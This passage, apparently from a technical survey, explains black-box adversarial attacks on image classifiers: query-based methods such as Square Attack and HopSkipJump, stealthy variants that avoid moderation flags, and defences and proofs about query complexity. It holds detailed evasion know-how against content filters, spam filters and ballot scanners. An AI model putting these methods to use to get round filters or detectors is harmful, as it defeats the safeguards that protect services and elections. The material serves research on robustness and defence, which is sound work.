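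The estimate is crude. If m is much smaller than the number of features d, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(m/d), where 1 would be a perfect match. With 100 directions and 150,528 colour values, the cosine is about 0.026. This is still ten times better than a single random direction. Over the attacker's many steps, the errors point in unrelated directions and largely cancel, while the small correct parts add up.

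*Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017) applied this idea, under the name natural evolution strategies (NES), and reported using 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than previous methods. The paper also used NES for a targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service that gave only partial information about its scores.

The next reduction in queries came from priors, which are assumptions about the gradient that the attacker makes before measuring it. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, and the gradient at one step tends to resemble the gradient at the step before. The Bandits attack (2019) uses both. If the attacker treats each block of 4 by 4 pixels as one unit, the number of values to estimate falls from 150,528 to 9,408. The same 100 queries then give a cosine of about 0.10 instead of 0.026, provided that the gradient is similar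 within each block.

### Random search

Square Attack (2020) is the part of AutoAttack that neither uses nor estimates gradients. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (Acharya, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) describes the L-infinity version. The attacker first covers the image with random stripes, moving every value up or down by the full budget. Then they pick a square at random, replace its shift with a new one of the full budget up or down, and query the classifier. They keep the change if the margin has fallen and undo it otherwise. The squares start large and shrink as the attack goes on.

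An attack loses little by changing every input value by the maximum allowed. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that FGSM and PGD often find perturbations at the corners of the allowed region anyway, where every value is at its limit. The search therefore only has to choose whether to raise or lower each value, and each attempt takes one query.

Javeri and colleagues ran these attacks with a limit of 1,000 queries per image and an L-infinity budget of 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 levels out of 255. Against an undefended ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the untargeted Square Attack succeeded on 99.5% of images and averaged 134 queries per successful attack. Bandits succeeded on 87.1% and averaged 252. A complete attack can now take less than a two-thousandth of the queries that the naive method needs to estimate one gradient.

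### Finding the boundary with labels alone

Labels reveal little except near the decision boundary. As Lowd and Meek did with spam, the attacker therefore starts with an input that is already in the wrong class and brings it closer to the original. HopSkipJump (2020) does it in four steps:

1. Take any input in the wrong class. For a targeted attack, this is a photograph of the wanted class.
2. Find the decision boundary by bisection. Query the midpoint between this input and the original, keep the half of the line that contains the switch, and repeat. Ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the line.
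3. Estimate which way the wrong class lies. Query many points scattered closely around the boundary point, and average their directions, after reversing those that gave the original class.
4. Move in the estimated direction, deeper into the wrong class, then bisect back towards the original. The new boundary point should be closer to the original than the last one was. Repeat from step 3.

As an example of step 3, suppose an input has only two features and the wrong class lies directly to the right of the boundary point. The attacker tries the directions (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, −0.8), (−1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6). The first two give the wrong class and the last two give the original, so the attacker reverses the last two to (1, 0) and (0.8, −0.6). The average of the four is (0.8, −0.2), 14 degrees from the true direction. An image has far more features and needs far more probes, so this step uses most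 of the queries.

The original Boundary Attack of 2017 made no such estimate and moved at random. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) reports that the attack needed more than 100,000 queries to find the smallest perturbations reliably on ImageNet, and that its successors have reduced this number by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

SurFree (2021) also picks its directions at random, but searches along curves, using the geometry of a nearly flat boundary. CGBA (2023) estimates a direction and searches along a semicircle whose diameter runs from the original image to the current boundary point. Every other point on the semicircle is closer to the original than the current one, so any misclassified point the attacker finds there is an improvement.

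RayS (2020) works in the L-infinity norm. It moves every value by the same amount r, so a direction is a list of pluses and minuses. The attacker begins with all pluses and finds the smallest r that changes the label. They flip the signs of the whole image, then of each half, each quarter and so on, and keep a flip whenever a smaller r is enough to change the label. Like Square Attack, RayS reduces the problem to choosing signs, but it needs only the predicted labels.

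### Label-only attacks in 2026

Targeted attacks remain much harder than untargeted ones when the attacker sees only labels. RayS was built for untargeted attacks, where almost any direction eventually leads to some wrong class. Yuan and colleagues measured how often a direction reaches one particular target class at any distance. On ImageNet, directions towards a random photograph of some other class reached the target class 0.5% of the time, while directions towards a photograph of the target class reached it 10.1% of the time.

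GuidedRay rotates, crops, recolours or adds noise to a photograph of the target class, and turns each version into a list of signs. It uses one query per list to check whether the list reaches the target class at a chosen distance. Once a list passes, GuidedRay switches to flipping signs, as RayS does. With 5,000 queries on CIFAR-10, GuidedRay succeeded on 81.0% of images, compared with 51.8% for HopSkipJump and 38.9% for RayS.

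On ImageNet, the attack succeeded on 40.2% of photographs with a budget of 0.2. That budget allows changes of up to 51 brightness levels out of 255, which a person would easily notice, so invisible targeted attacks on large photographs must still take more than 5,000 queries in most cases. Success on ImageNet rose to 77.4% when the attacker had 30 photographs of the target class instead of one, and 30 pictures of a common object are easy to find.

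*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents LGC, an attack that reduces the number of values to search. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers and rebuilds the image from that list. The attacker runs CGBA's search on the compressed list, then adds only the difference between two rebuilt images to the original, so that the autoencoder's blurring doesn't show.

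Against an ImageNet ResNet-50, the average untargeted perturbation had an L2 norm of 7.3 after 1,000 queries, compared with 29.0 for HopSkipJump. After 10,000 queries, the figures were 2.4 and 4.7. An L2 norm of 2.4 on an image this size means that each value typically changes by 1.6 brightness levels.

Khine and colleagues claim that their attack, LGC, reduces the size of targeted perturbations sixfold over the state of the art on the same network. They compare it with CGBA, which did badly in this test. After 10,000 queries, CGBA's perturbation was still 77.9, while HopSkipJump's was 21.6 and LGC's was 12.8, so the reduction over the better rival is about 1.7-fold. The targeted version of LGC also sometimes adjusts its starting point by gradient descent on a classification loss. If that loss comes from the target model, the attack isn't strictly label-only. On a vision transformer, a newer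 network design, CGBA found smaller untargeted perturbations than LGC (1.7 versus 3.1).

Adversarial training also makes these attacks harder. With the same 5,000 queries and budget of 0.03, GuidedRay's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.0% to 5.7% when the target was adversarially trained.

### Measured counts

The table gives results from 2026 tests on undefended classifiers. Budgets are on a scale from 0 to 1, and averages cover successful attacks only.

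| Attack (output it uses) | Data | Norm and budget | Targeted? | Query limit | Success | Average queries | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits (scores) | ImageNet | L-infinity, 0.05 | No | 1,000 | 87.1% | 252 | Javeri and colleagues |
| Square Attack (scores) | ImageNet | L-infinity, 0.05 | No | 1,000 | 99.5% | 134 | Javeri and colleagues |
| Square Attack (scores) | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 0.05 | No | 1,000 | 99.4% | 112 | Javeri and colleagues |
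| Square Attack (scores) | CIFAR-10 | L2, 1.0 | No | 1,000 | 87.8% | 466 | Javeri and colleagues |
| HopSkipJump (labels) | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 0.03 | Yes | 5,000 | 51.8% | 2,556 | Yuan and colleagues |
| RayS (labels) | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 0.03 | Yes | 5,000 | 38.9% | 1,664 | Yuan and colleagues |
| GuidedRay (labels) | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 0.03 | Yes | 5,000 | 81.0% | 1,628 | Yuan and colleagues |
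| HopSkipJump (labels) | ImageNet | L-infinity, 0.2 | Yes | 5,000 | 35.5% | 1,654 | Yuan and colleagues |
| RayS (labels) | ImageNet | L-infinity, 0.2 | Yes | 5,000 | 0% | none succeeded | Yuan and colleagues |
| GuidedRay (labels) | ImageNet | L-infinity, 0.2 | Yes | 5,000 | 40.2% | 1,169 | Yuan and colleagues |
| SurFree (labels) | Ballot bubbles | L2, 2 | Two classes only | 10,000 | 50.0% | not given | Acharya and colleagues |

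Average query counts can be misleading, because an attack that succeeds only on the easiest images seems to need few queries. HopSkipJump averaged fewer queries on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, although it succeeded less often on ImageNet.

The ballot row shows the result for one of the eight classifiers that Acharya and colleagues tested, each of which decides whether a voter has filled in a bubble. Half of the test images were blank and half were filled. Many of the attacks stopped at exactly 50% success, probably because they could fool the classifier on one class but not the other.

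Acharya and colleagues also printed the adversarial ballots and scanned them back in. Square Attack had reduced one network's accuracy to 0.4%, but after printing and scanning, the network classified all of those images correctly. On a transformer, printing and scanning raised accuracy under Square Attack by 39.6 percentage points, compared with 4 points under a white-box attack in an earlier study. This is probably because a query attack stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves the input just across the boundary, where a little printer noise can push it back. An attacker who needs a physical object would have to use more queries to move the input well past the boundary.

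### Queries that raise an alarm

So far every query has counted the same. But when someone tries to get a banned image past a content filter, each query that gets flagged may alert a moderator or count against the attacker's account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argued in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that researchers should count flagged queries separately, because they do the attacker more harm than the rest.

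Bisection works poorly under this rule because about half of its queries land on the flagged side, as do about half of the probes that HopSkipJump scatters around the boundary. Salmani and colleagues give the example of X, which allowed 2,400 posts a day but suspended accounts after roughly 5 to 10 violations. With a limit of 10 violations, an attacker using an ordinary label-only method would lose the account after about 20 posts.

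Debenedetti and colleagues replaced bisection with a line search, in which the attacker starts on the safe side and moves towards the original in small steps until a query is flagged. Suppose the boundary is at one of 1,000 equally likely positions. Bisection takes about 10 queries, 5 of them flagged, while the line search takes about 500, with one flagged.

Salmani and colleagues found that the stealthy version of HopSkipJump made about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. In their example, 100 flagged queries would use up 10 accounts, but a million unflagged ones would reach the daily limit on about 400. The stealthy attack therefore raises fewer flags but can use up more accounts if the attacker opens a new one each time they reach the limit.

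Salmani and colleagues instead minimise

total cost = (flagged queries) × c + (unflagged queries)

where c is the cost of a flagged query relative to an unflagged one. Ordinary attacks in effect assume that c is 1, and the stealthy ones that it is infinite. For values in between, the attacker should split the remaining interval in the ratio 1 to c, with the short part on the safe side. If a flag costs 9 times as much as an ordinary query, the attacker tests a point one tenth of the way along. The chance of a flag is then 10%, and the average cost of a query is 1.8, compared with 5 for bisection. Each query also narrows the interval less, so the real saving is about a quarter. At c = 1,000, bisection cost about 2.5 times as much as this search.

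They changed the direction estimate similarly, moving the probes back into the safe side and giving more weight to the rarer flagged answers. On an ImageNet classifier, with c = 1,000 and a weighted query total of 250,000, the two changes together cut HopSkipJump's median L2 perturbation from 23.7 to 12.3. At c = 2 or 5 the gains were mostly small. The modified attacks also beat the stealthy attack when only flagged queries counted, the case it was designed for. The stealthy attack had replaced HopSkipJump's direction estimate with a less efficient one, which apparently added more flagged queries than its careful line search saved.

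### Noise and distorted scores

A defender who has to return scores can make them less useful to an attacker, for example by adding random noise to each input, though this also reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary images. Attackers can respond by sending the same query several times and averaging the scores.

A defence can also distort the scores systematically without changing the label. AAA (2022) does this by making the attacker's progress look like a setback. In its simplest form, with intervals of length 6, it reports a true margin of 5 as 1 and a true margin of 4 as 2. An attacker who lowers the true margin from 5 to 4 therefore sees it rise from 1 to 2, and undoes the change.

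In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) tested AAA against an attacker who expects this. The attacker follows Square Attack's usual rule until progress stalls, then keeps changes that seem to make things worse, and switches back at the next stall. Their own defence divides each interval into narrow strips and makes real progress look like a setback in only some of them, so no fixed direction works for long. They also tried simulated annealing, in which the attacker accepts some apparent setbacks at random, but less and less often.

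The table shows the target's remaining accuracy on ImageNet photographs after 2,500 queries with an L-infinity budget of 0.05. The target, a WideResNet-50, classified all the photographs correctly before any attack or defence.

| Defence | Ordinary Square Attack | Reversing when stuck | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 5.9% | 58.1% |
| Stronger input noise | 53.3% | 55.7% | 56.2% |
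| AAA, simplest form | 73.4% | 22.2% | 61.9% |
| AAA, wave-shaped form | 52.4% | 36.8% | 55.9% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 72.3% | 71.9% | 60.9% |

AAA's simplest form looked the strongest against the ordinary attack but was the weakest of the defences against an attacker who knew about it. Fu and colleagues' lowest result against their own defence, Dashed Line Defense, was 60.9% accuracy, which they take as the outcome when attacker and defender both use their best strategies. That seems too generous, because the 60.9% came from simulated annealing, which is a weak attack even on an undefended network. It left such a network with 58.1% accuracy, compared with 1.6% for the ordinary attack, so the defence added less than three points. The tactics they tried work poorly against Dashed Line Defense, but a better one may exist.

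They also prove that the ordinary attack, which keeps only steps that appear to help, rarely succeeds against a randomised version of the defence, even with unlimited queries. Its chance of success is at most 0.05% if no step changes the margin by more than 0.5, the intervals are 6 long, and the two kinds of strip are equally common. The proof also assumes that the image starts with a margin of at least 6. In the experiment, the ordinary attack still fooled the network on about 28% of images, so real images and attacks evidently don't always meet these conditions.

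Javeri and colleagues' Gradient Confusion Defense uses more information about the model. For each query, it computes how the true scores depend on the input, then changes the reported probabilities so that the gradient an attacker would infer points away from the true one. The predicted label stays the same, and each answer takes about 15% longer to compute. On CIFAR-10, the defense lowered Square Attack's success rate within 1,000 queries from 99.4% to 30.7%. The successful attacks needed an average of 11 queries, down from 112, because only the easiest images were still vulnerable.

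On an ImageNet transformer, two adaptive attacks did worse against this defence than the ordinary L-infinity Square Attack, which succeeded on 33.8% of images. Averaging ten answers per query succeeded on 24.0%, and reversing direction when progress stalled succeeded on 30.1%. Averaging doesn't help against a defence that contains no randomness, and it uses up the 1,000 queries ten times as fast. Neither attack was designed around how this defence works, so its resistance to a real adaptive attack is still unknown. Against AAA, another defence, the same two attacks did raise the success rate, from 26.7% to 40.5%.

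Both of these 2026 defences have faced some adaptive attacks, but only ones that their own designers chose. Both are also limited by design, because they never change the label. An attacker can therefore ignore the scores and use a label-only attack, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge for their defence. At best, these defences force the attacker to make as many queries as a label-only attack needs, which is typically thousands instead of a hundred or so.

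### Detecting similar queries

A service can also monitor its queries for signs of an attack. Label-only attacks send up to tens of thousands of very similar queries, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026). A stateful detector stores recent queries and compares each new one with them, so the service can block or investigate a customer who sends too many near-copies. Unlike distorting the scores, this also works against label-only attacks.

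An attacker who knows about the detector can spread the queries over many accounts, or crop, rotate and recolour each image so that it no longer matches the others. Comparing queries across accounts would defeat the first method, but the service would have to search far more stored images and would probably raise more false alarms, for instance when many people upload the same popular picture. Altering the images makes each answer less informative, because the answer also reflects changes unrelated to the attack. A convincing test of a detector would therefore have to measure how many extra queries an attacker needs to stay below its similarity threshold.

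Detection also changes which attack takes the least effort. Fu and colleagues note that it forces attackers to use fewer queries, even if each one takes longer to prepare. An attack that succeeds after 134 queries gives a detector few queries to examine. The stealthy attack that avoids content flags gives it far more, because its million unflagged queries are nearly all small variations on one image. A service that uses both a content filter and a similarity detector leaves the attacker no kind of query to use freely.

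## What can be proved about the number of queries an attacker needs?

Square Attack fools an undefended image classifier in a little over a hundred queries on average, but a future attack might need fewer. Only a proof can show that every possible attack needs at least a certain number of queries, and so far the proofs cover simple classifiers and artificial tasks.

### The cheapest input that gets through

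In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek imagine an attacker with an ideal input, such as the sales pitch a spammer would most like to send, which the filter blocks. Any other input x has a cost

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

where xᵃ is the ideal input and aᵢ is the price of changing feature i by one unit. Removing the product's name, for example, might cost more than adding a stray word. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any input that the filter accepts. The attacker starts with one blocked input and one accepted input, can query anything, and sees only labels.

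Finding the accepted input with the lowest cost may take too many queries, so Lowd and Meek also ask when an attacker can find one whose cost is at most k times the minimum. The number of queries must be polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features n and of the length of the classifier's description. With 100 features, n² is 10,000, while the exponential 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

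With some classifiers, an attacker may need exponentially many queries. Suppose a filter accepts only two messages, and the attacker starts with the one less useful to them. The filter blocks everything else, so the attacker can only find the other accepted message by guessing, and with n binary features there are up to 2ⁿ messages to try.

Linear classifiers are much easier to attack. If the features are continuous, an attacker can get within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum cost for any ε above zero. The lowest-cost attack changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. To find that feature, the attacker moves to a point near the boundary and measures how far each feature must move to flip the label. A feature with half the weight has to move twice as far. Each measurement uses bisection, so it takes few queries.

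With Boolean features, such as words that are either present or absent, the attacker can't keep increasing the most effective feature. Deciding whether a given word can affect the filter's answer is NP-complete, and nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for such problems. But Lowd and Meek proved that if all changes count equally, an attacker can find an accepted message with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker starts from the accepted message, undoes every change that isn't needed to get past the filter, and then tries to replace two changes with one new one, repeating both steps until neither helps. If an accepted message with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most useful change would have more effect than the two least useful changes in the current message combined, so one of the attempted replacements would have worked.

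Tests of this method used two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with 1,000 runs for each combination of filter and word list. The tests measured the attacker's effort as the number of words changed.

| Words available | Filter | Median cost | Median excess over minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 13.6% | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
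| 23,000 from a dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 16.7% | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| 1,000 most common | Naive Bayes | 34 | 10.5% | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| 1,000 most common | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10.8% | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| 1,000 at random | Naive Bayes | 31 | 12.0% | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| 1,000 at random | Maximum entropy | 12 | 15.8% | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The worst result was 50% above the minimum, within the theorem's limit of 100%. Using a shorter word list cut the number of queries by about 90% and added only a few words to the message. The table excludes 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs, in which the attack couldn't start because swapping words between the two starting messages revealed no useful words.

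### Classifiers with one convex class

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to classifiers that divide the inputs into two classes, at least one of them convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. These classifiers include linear classifiers, as well as anomaly detectors that accept everything inside a sphere around normal behaviour.

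Suppose the blocked class is convex and the cost of changing an input follows Lowd and Meek's formula. The inputs with cost at most C form a diamond around the ideal input, with two corners for each feature, one for raising it and one for lowering it. If the classifier blocks every corner, it must block the whole diamond because the blocked class is convex, so the minimum cost is above C. If it accepts a corner, the attacker has an input with cost C. With D features, 2D queries are enough to tell which case holds.

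The attacker can then bisect on C. Suppose there are 10 features and the minimum cost is 5, but the attacker knows only that it lies between 1 and 16 and wants to get within 10% of it. Because the accuracy goal is a ratio, each step tests the geometric mean of the two limits, which is the square root of their product.

| Step | Known limits | Cost tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 16 | 4 | All 20 corners blocked |
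| 2 | 4 to 16 | 8 | A corner accepted |
| 3 | 4 to 8 | 5.66 | A corner accepted |
| 4 | 4 to 5.66 | 4.76 | All 20 corners blocked |
| 5 | 4.76 to 5.66 | 5.19 | A corner accepted |

The limits are now 4.76 and 5.19, a ratio of 1.09, so the attacker stops with an input whose cost is 5.19. The search took at most 100 queries. With 1,000 features it would take at most 10,000, and Nelson and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee success with fewer than 1,000 queries. They also give a faster search that comes close to this lower bound.

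This attacker has learned very little about the boundary. Mapping the whole boundary of a convex class can take exponentially many queries, because its shape may differ in every direction. To evade the classifier, the attacker needs only one input that is close enough to the original input under every classifier consistent with the answers so far, even if those classifiers differ on all other inputs.

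If the accepted class is the convex one, the accepted input that requires the least change may not be at a corner. Nelson and colleagues' method for this case samples the accepted region at random and repeatedly cuts away parts that can't contain an input requiring less change. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it takes on the order of D⁵ queries, which is polynomial but comes to about 10¹⁵ with 1,000 features.

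The choice of norm matters even more. When the blocked class is convex and the cost is the L2 norm, every method needs at least

α^((D − 2)/2) queries, where α = (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1)

in the worst case. To get within a factor of 2 of the minimum, ε is 1 and α is 4/3. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 colour values, this gives about 10¹⁹¹ queries. Yet searching along 6,144 directions, two per value, gets within a factor of about 55. Real attacks succeed with far fewer queries than 10¹⁹¹ because they don't have to come so close to the minimum, and because the bound describes the hardest classifier in the family.

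### Half the damage of a fully informed attacker

All these results count the queries needed to disguise one input. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, study attacks on inputs in general. Their attacker queries the classifier, then chooses a perturbation for every possible input, within the perturbation budget. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries that lets some attacker do at least half the damage of a fully informed one, with a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training set. For example, if an attacker who knew the weights could fool the classifier on 40% of inputs, the querying attacker would have to fool it on at least 20%.

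This attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the distribution of the data, the correct labels and the learning algorithm, but not the training set or any random choices the algorithm makes. An attacker who also knew those could train an identical model and wouldn't need any queries.

The lower bound comes from counting plans. Each answer is one of two labels, so q queries can lead to at most 2^q different plans. Suppose no single plan works against more than a share s of the classifiers that training could produce. All the plans together then work against at most 2^q · s of them. If the attacker's permitted chance of failure is κ, this must be at least 1 − κ, so

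q ≥ log₂((1 − κ) / s)

With κ = 0.01 and s equal to one in a million, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. The share s is small when training could produce many different decision boundaries, a property Głuch and Urbanke describe as high entropy. The argument doesn't apply directly to classifiers that return scores, because each answer can then take more than two values.

Głuch and Urbanke's first example is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. The data lie on two parallel line segments, one per class, and the attacker can move a point by a tenth of the gap between them. The boundary depends only on nearby training examples, so learning its shape in one place doesn't help the attacker anywhere else. The attacker therefore needs on the order of m queries, where m is the number of training examples. If the classifier were linear,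 the attacker would need only two bisections to locate the boundary on the same data, however large m was.

In another example, a quadratic network, whose units square their inputs, must distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3 in d dimensions. In an earlier experiment with d = 500, such a network had an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, yet a perturbation of length 0.18 was enough to fool it on about half of the inputs. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, whose weak spots could lie in any direction because the data look the same from every direction. Finding them takes on the order of d queries. Głuch and Urbanke proved this for a simplified model in which the errors form a single randomly rotated cap on one of the spheres. They conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack, and expect on the order of d² queries to be enough, since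 about d² numbers describe an ellipsoid.

Both proofs replace "half the damage" with a share of 1 − λ but don't specify λ. If λ is small, they rule out only an attack that uses few queries and does nearly all the possible damage.

Głuch and Urbanke also derive a minimum number of queries from accuracy alone, log₂(η / (3Cδ)). Here δ is the error rate, η is the share of inputs that a fully informed attacker can fool, and Cδ is the highest chance of error at any point the attacker can reach. Even with δ = 10⁻²⁰, η = 0.5 and the ideal C of 1, the guaranteed minimum is only about 64 queries.

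Proofs that an attack needs few queries can also help the defender. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) considers an attacker who must find an adversarial input whenever one exists. If the attacker can do this with polynomially many queries, and the family of classifiers meets a technical condition, a defender can learn a robust classifier from relatively few examples, though doing so may take an impractical amount of computation.

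### Tasks where the defender has the hard problem

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) describes a task in which a simple linear classifier does well on unmodified inputs and a robust classifier also exists. A learner with unlimited time could find the robust classifier from relatively few examples. But the paper proves that no efficient algorithm can find it in the statistical query model, where the algorithm sees estimated averages over the data instead of individual examples. The proof needs no cryptographic assumption, but it doesn't cover algorithms outside that model.

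*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) covers all efficient algorithms by adding a cryptographic assumption. The task is to distinguish random strings of bits from the output of a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random. Each string also carries an extra feature that reveals its class. A classifier that relies on this feature is accurate until an attacker changes it. A robust classifier has to recognise the generator's output, which is easy with the two prime factors of a certain large number N but infeasible without them under the quadratic residuosity assumption. Roughly, this assumption says that no efficient algorithm can tell which numbers are remainders of squares after division by N unless it has the factors.

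Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, pointed out that even with the factors, the known robust classifier is efficient only if the attacker changes a small, constant number of bits. They used error-correcting codes to build a task whose robust classifier tolerates changes to an eighth of the bits but is infeasible to learn. This result assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Another version assumes that it is hard to solve large systems of linear equations with random errors, a problem called learning parity with noise or learning with errors. They also constructed tasks in which every robust classifier takes too long to run, assuming only that some functions are hard to compute on average.

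They also proved a converse. If a task has an efficient robust classifier but learning one is infeasible, the task can be turned into a one-way function. They would be surprised if ordinary image classification contained hidden cryptography, so they suggest that efficient training methods exist for natural tasks but researchers haven't found them. However, they count learning as infeasible only if a single attacker defeats every efficiently learned classifier, so natural tasks could still be hard in a weaker sense.

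### Tasks where the attacker has the hard problem

In the tasks above, the attacker only has to change the revealing feature, so the difficulty is no obstacle. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, instead required the attacker to solve the hard problem.

One construction starts with any vulnerable classifier and attaches a digital signature to each input. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. The input also includes the public key, encoded with an error-correcting code so that it stays readable after small changes. The new classifier rejects the input if the signature is invalid, and otherwise passes it to the original classifier.

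An attacker who changes the signed content must forge a new signature, which is infeasible. Adversarial inputs still exist, because someone with unlimited computing power could try every possible signature, and a short signature adds little to the size of the perturbation. So the classifier is robust against realistic attackers even though an ordinary certificate would fail. Garg and colleagues also built a task in which the classifier labels every input instead of rejecting some.

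The scheme only prevents small changes to inputs that someone else has signed. Anyone can generate a new pair of keys, so an attacker can make an input from scratch and sign it.

### Do the assumptions still stand?

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist (Quanta Magazine, *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography*, 2022). The table lists the publicly known status of each assumption in early December 2026.

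| Result | Who has the hard problem | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn | Defender | None, but only for statistical query algorithms | Proved |
| Bubeck, Lee and colleagues | Defender | Quadratic residuosity | No public break |
| Degwekar and colleagues | Defender | Functions that are hard on average | No public break |
| Degwekar and colleagues | Defender | One-way functions | No public break |
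| Degwekar and colleagues | Defender | Learning parity with noise, or learning with errors | No public break |
| Garg and colleagues | Attacker | One-way functions that take exponential time to reverse | Partly weakened |

Garg and colleagues need the exponential assumption to keep signatures short. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, reports that OpenAI's disproof came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* notes that the result doesn't directly break existing encryption. The result does rule out exponentially hard one-way functions that a circuit of size proportional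 to the input can compute, because reversing such a function is a 3-SAT problem of about the same size. Functions that need larger circuits could still qualify. The construction would also work under a weaker assumption, such as that reversing a function on n bits takes time 2^√n, but the signatures would be somewhat longer.

Learning with errors is a problem about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks some lattice problems faster than earlier methods, but only at enormous key sizes. Reviewers told NPR that it was completely impractical (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). The algorithm applies to structured lattices, whereas plain learning with errors uses unstructured ones. According to a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To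 Crack Encryption* (2026), Anthropic's other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices.

The quadratic residuosity assumption is less secure in the long run, since a large quantum computer could factor N. thezvi reports in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that unpublished advances at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted official warnings in early December. Until the details are public, outsiders can't tell whether those advances affect factoring.

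### Why deployed networks have no useful guarantee

The evasion theorems don't apply to a typical deep network, because its classes are neither linear nor convex. Even within the families of classifiers they cover, the lower bounds show only that some classifier is hard to evade, so a company can't use them to conclude that its own is.

Głuch and Urbanke's counting argument applies to any learning algorithm with two classes, but using it requires calculating s, the share of possible trained networks that the best single plan defeats. Nobody knows how to do this for a large network. The share may well be high, since adversarial inputs often transfer between networks. If one plan did half the possible damage to 1% of the networks that training could produce, the formula would guarantee a minimum of only 7 queries.

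A defender can add randomness to make the boundary less predictable, and Głuch and Urbanke describe a defence that does this for any accurate two-class model. But to guarantee that an attacker needs on the order of k queries, the perturbation budget must be about k√d times smaller than the gap between the classes, where d is the number of input dimensions. For a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph and a guarantee of 100 queries, the budget must be roughly 1/39,000 of the gap, ignoring constants.

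Signatures avoid this limit, but they require a trusted party to sign every input, and ordinary photographs aren't signed. Garg and colleagues leave open whether adversarial inputs for image classification can be hard to compute without such additions.

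## Can the attacker practise on a copy or on a different model?

In the attacks described so far, the attacker searches for each adversarial input on the target. An attacker can instead search on a surrogate, where they can compute gradients and nobody counts the queries, and send the target only the finished input. The surrogate can be a copy built from the target's answers, or a different model trained for the same task. Building a copy requires querying the target, but it only has to be built once and can be used for every later input. A different model may require no queries to the target during the search, but the input then has to transfer to the target.

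### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked a digit classifier that ran on the servers of MetaMind, a deep-learning company. MetaMind had trained the network automatically on images that the researchers uploaded. It returned only labels and didn't reveal the architecture. The attack had four steps:

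1. Collect a few suitable images. One run started with 150 digits from a public test set, and another with 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad.
2. Query the target for the label of each image, and train a surrogate on the results.
3. Use the surrogate's gradient to find how the score of each image's label changes, and move every pixel by 0.1 in the direction the gradient gives, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Adding the new images doubles the set.
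4. Query the target for the new labels, retrain the surrogate, and repeat from step 3.

Six doublings turn 100 images into 6,400, so the trackpad run took 6,400 queries and the other run, by the same calculation, took 9,600. Step 3 places the queries where the surrogate's output is changing, which helps the surrogate learn the target's decision boundary. When the researchers queried random noise instead, the surrogate failed to learn.

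They then ran FGSM on the surrogate with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 and sent the altered digits to MetaMind. Its network misclassified 84.24% of 10,000 digits when the surrogate's training had started from test-set images, and 78.72% when it had started from the trackpad drawings. That budget lets each pixel change by up to about 77 of 255 brightness levels, so the changes are obvious, but the digits stay readable.

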